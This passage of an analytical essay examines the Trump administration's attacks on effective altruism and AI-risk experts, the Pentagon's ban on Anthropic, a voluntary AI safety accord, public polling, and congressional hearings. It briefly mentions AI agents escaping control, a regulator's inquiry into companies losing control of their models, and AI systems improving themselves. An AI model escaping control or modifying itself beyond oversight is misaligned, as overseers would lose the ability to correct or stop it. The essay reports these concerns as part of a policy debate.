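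Parts of this have some basis. Singer's argument about the drowning child implies that a foreigner's life matters as much as a neighbour's, and a politician can fairly object to that. Some effective altruists campaign for shrimp welfare, but giving an animal's suffering some weight is different from ranking it above a family's. The author also listed abortion, veganism and legal protections for "digital minds", without directly connecting any of them to Amodei. None of these complaints is evidence about whether companies can control their AI agents.

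### Belief, money and disloyalty

Earlier critics had accused the experts of holding a creed or serving a financial interest. Trump's officials and allies also accused them of disloyalty to the United States, often in the same statement as the earlier charges.

| Who and when | Accusation | Kind | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, October 2025 | Anthropic spreads fear to win favourable rules | Money | Clauses that cost rivals more than Anthropic |
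| Sacks, November 2025 | Donors manufactured public distrust | Money and belief | Opinion that changes where and when donors spend |
| Hegseth, February 2026 | Altruist rhetoric hides an attempt to control the military | Belief and disloyalty | Interference with an operation |
| Trump, September 2026 | Fear of AI is a hoax, and a plot against data centres helps only China | Disloyalty | Chinese money or instructions |
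| Political adviser, September 2026 | The movement puts foreigners and shrimp before Americans | Belief and disloyalty | Decisions that sacrificed American interests |

An accusation of disloyalty invites a harsher response than one of bias or a conflict of interest. The government can ask an expert with a conflict of interest for disclosure, and it can seek a second opinion if a worldview might have biased the expert. Neither is enough for someone working against the country, so officials would want to exclude that person altogether. Congress had saboteurs and hostile foreign powers in mind when it wrote the first law that Hegseth used against Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had no articulable reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

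The accusations are also hard to reconcile. A company that cared only about profit would probably have dropped two contract clauses to keep a $200 million agreement, especially when Anthropic estimated that the full ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A cynic could reply that standing up to the Pentagon was good advertising. In court, the government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. But Lin had blocked the ban before then, so those reports don't show what the ban would have cost.

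### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit reported, however, that Trump called it "morally binding".

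Five days earlier, Curi and Caputo had published their article about the memo. According to Mondaq, the Department of War had until 30 September, the day after the signing, to end all its work with Anthropic. So the government was removing Anthropic's products as a national security risk while the president accepted the company's promises about safety.

An outside auditor would be unnecessary if the danger were a hoax. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over hacking incidents and loss of control of their models. One possible explanation for the inconsistency is that officials disagree. Forlini observes that the administration rarely takes a single position on AI, although its officials shared a dislike of effective altruism. Another is that Trump rejects talk of extinction but takes hacking seriously.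 An election was also five weeks away, and a voluntary accord let him respond to public concern without a law. The accord is at least consistent with his opposition to regulation, because it leaves the companies in charge of their own controls.

### The administration's case

The administration's strongest argument concerns China, and it doesn't depend on what effective altruists believe. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the United States could lose a military and economic advantage that it might never recover. At a Senate hearing that autumn on AI agents that escape control, two senators disagreed about how China would behave, which neither could know. One argued that China's government would stop any system it couldn't control, so there was no real race. The other replied that China "isn't concerned with human life".

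The argument depends on how large the danger is. If the danger is small, slowing down gives up an advantage for little benefit, but if it is large, there is little value in being first to build a system that nobody can control. Officials could have argued that the experts' estimates are too high, and some serious forecasters would support them, but calling the experts' ideology dystopian does not show this.

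Regulation also has costs, since a start-up that has to follow different rules in every state may spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. Forlini reports that the administration also fears a slowdown could bring down the American stock market, which AI companies' shares have lifted. This worry is reasonable, since many people's pensions depend on share prices, but it also gives the administration its own reason to want the warnings to be wrong.

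The complaint about unelected donors also has some merit. A handful of very rich people have paid for much of the work on AI risk, and Congress's advisers have included people whose salaries came from one of their foundations. Voters are entitled to know who funds both sides. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Marc Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology. If funding from unelected donors were a reason to reject a position on AI, it would be a reason to reject most of them.

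Effective altruism also has critics outside Trump's camp. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". The donor's investment is another conflict of interest, but the remark suggests that few powerful people wanted to defend the movement Trump's allies were attacking.

### Opinion, lawmakers and bills

The September campaign doesn't seem to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. David Shor's polling, which thezvi reproduces, had a similar result. He also found that large majorities in both parties favored immediate government action, even after pollsters reminded people of competition with China. Still, AI ranked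 only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime.

These polls can't isolate the campaign's effect, because within about three weeks Americans heard about Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay, further incidents at OpenAI and Trump's reply to all of it. The attacks may have drawn attention to the warnings, or they may have reassured some Republicans and kept the figures from rising further. A pollster could test this by showing the Department of War's post to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves' answers, as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines about extinction. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

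Experts gained access to lawmakers in the same weeks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the magazine Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon's resignation, he went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, and about six came through the room, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" The witnesses at the Senate hearing included METR's president, Chris Painter, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. An observer whose account Mowshowitz reprints on his blog, thezvi, thought senators of both parties understood the problem well and wanted new legislation and stricter liability for AI developers. One senator asked whether Congress should ban AI systems from improving themselves. Both the observer and Mowshowitz share the experts' concern, and a single hearing is weak evidence of what the rest of Congress thinks.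 But the campaign did not stop lawmakers from inviting these experts.

Access has not yet led to a law. Neither of the AI bills that Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte proposed in July seems to have passed by early autumn. That suits the administration, but the attacks on effective altruism may have made no difference, because Congress rarely passes a major law in the last months before an election.

The administration had limited power over legislators even before the campaign. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. That December, a month after Sacks complained of the "Doomer Industrial Complex", Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Later that month New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers. Sacks's complaints may have helped to justify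 Trump's order, but the administration had wanted to override state laws before Sacks complained.

The movement does not seem to have shrunk either. In November Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now" and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

The clearest effects were on Anthropic, and they came from government orders rather than slogans. Before Lin's injunction in March, more than a hundred business customers had told the company they feared being associated with it, and one partner had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. After the appeals court's ruling, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In mid-November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer was still advising military contractors to work out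 where they used Claude, in case the department told them to stop.
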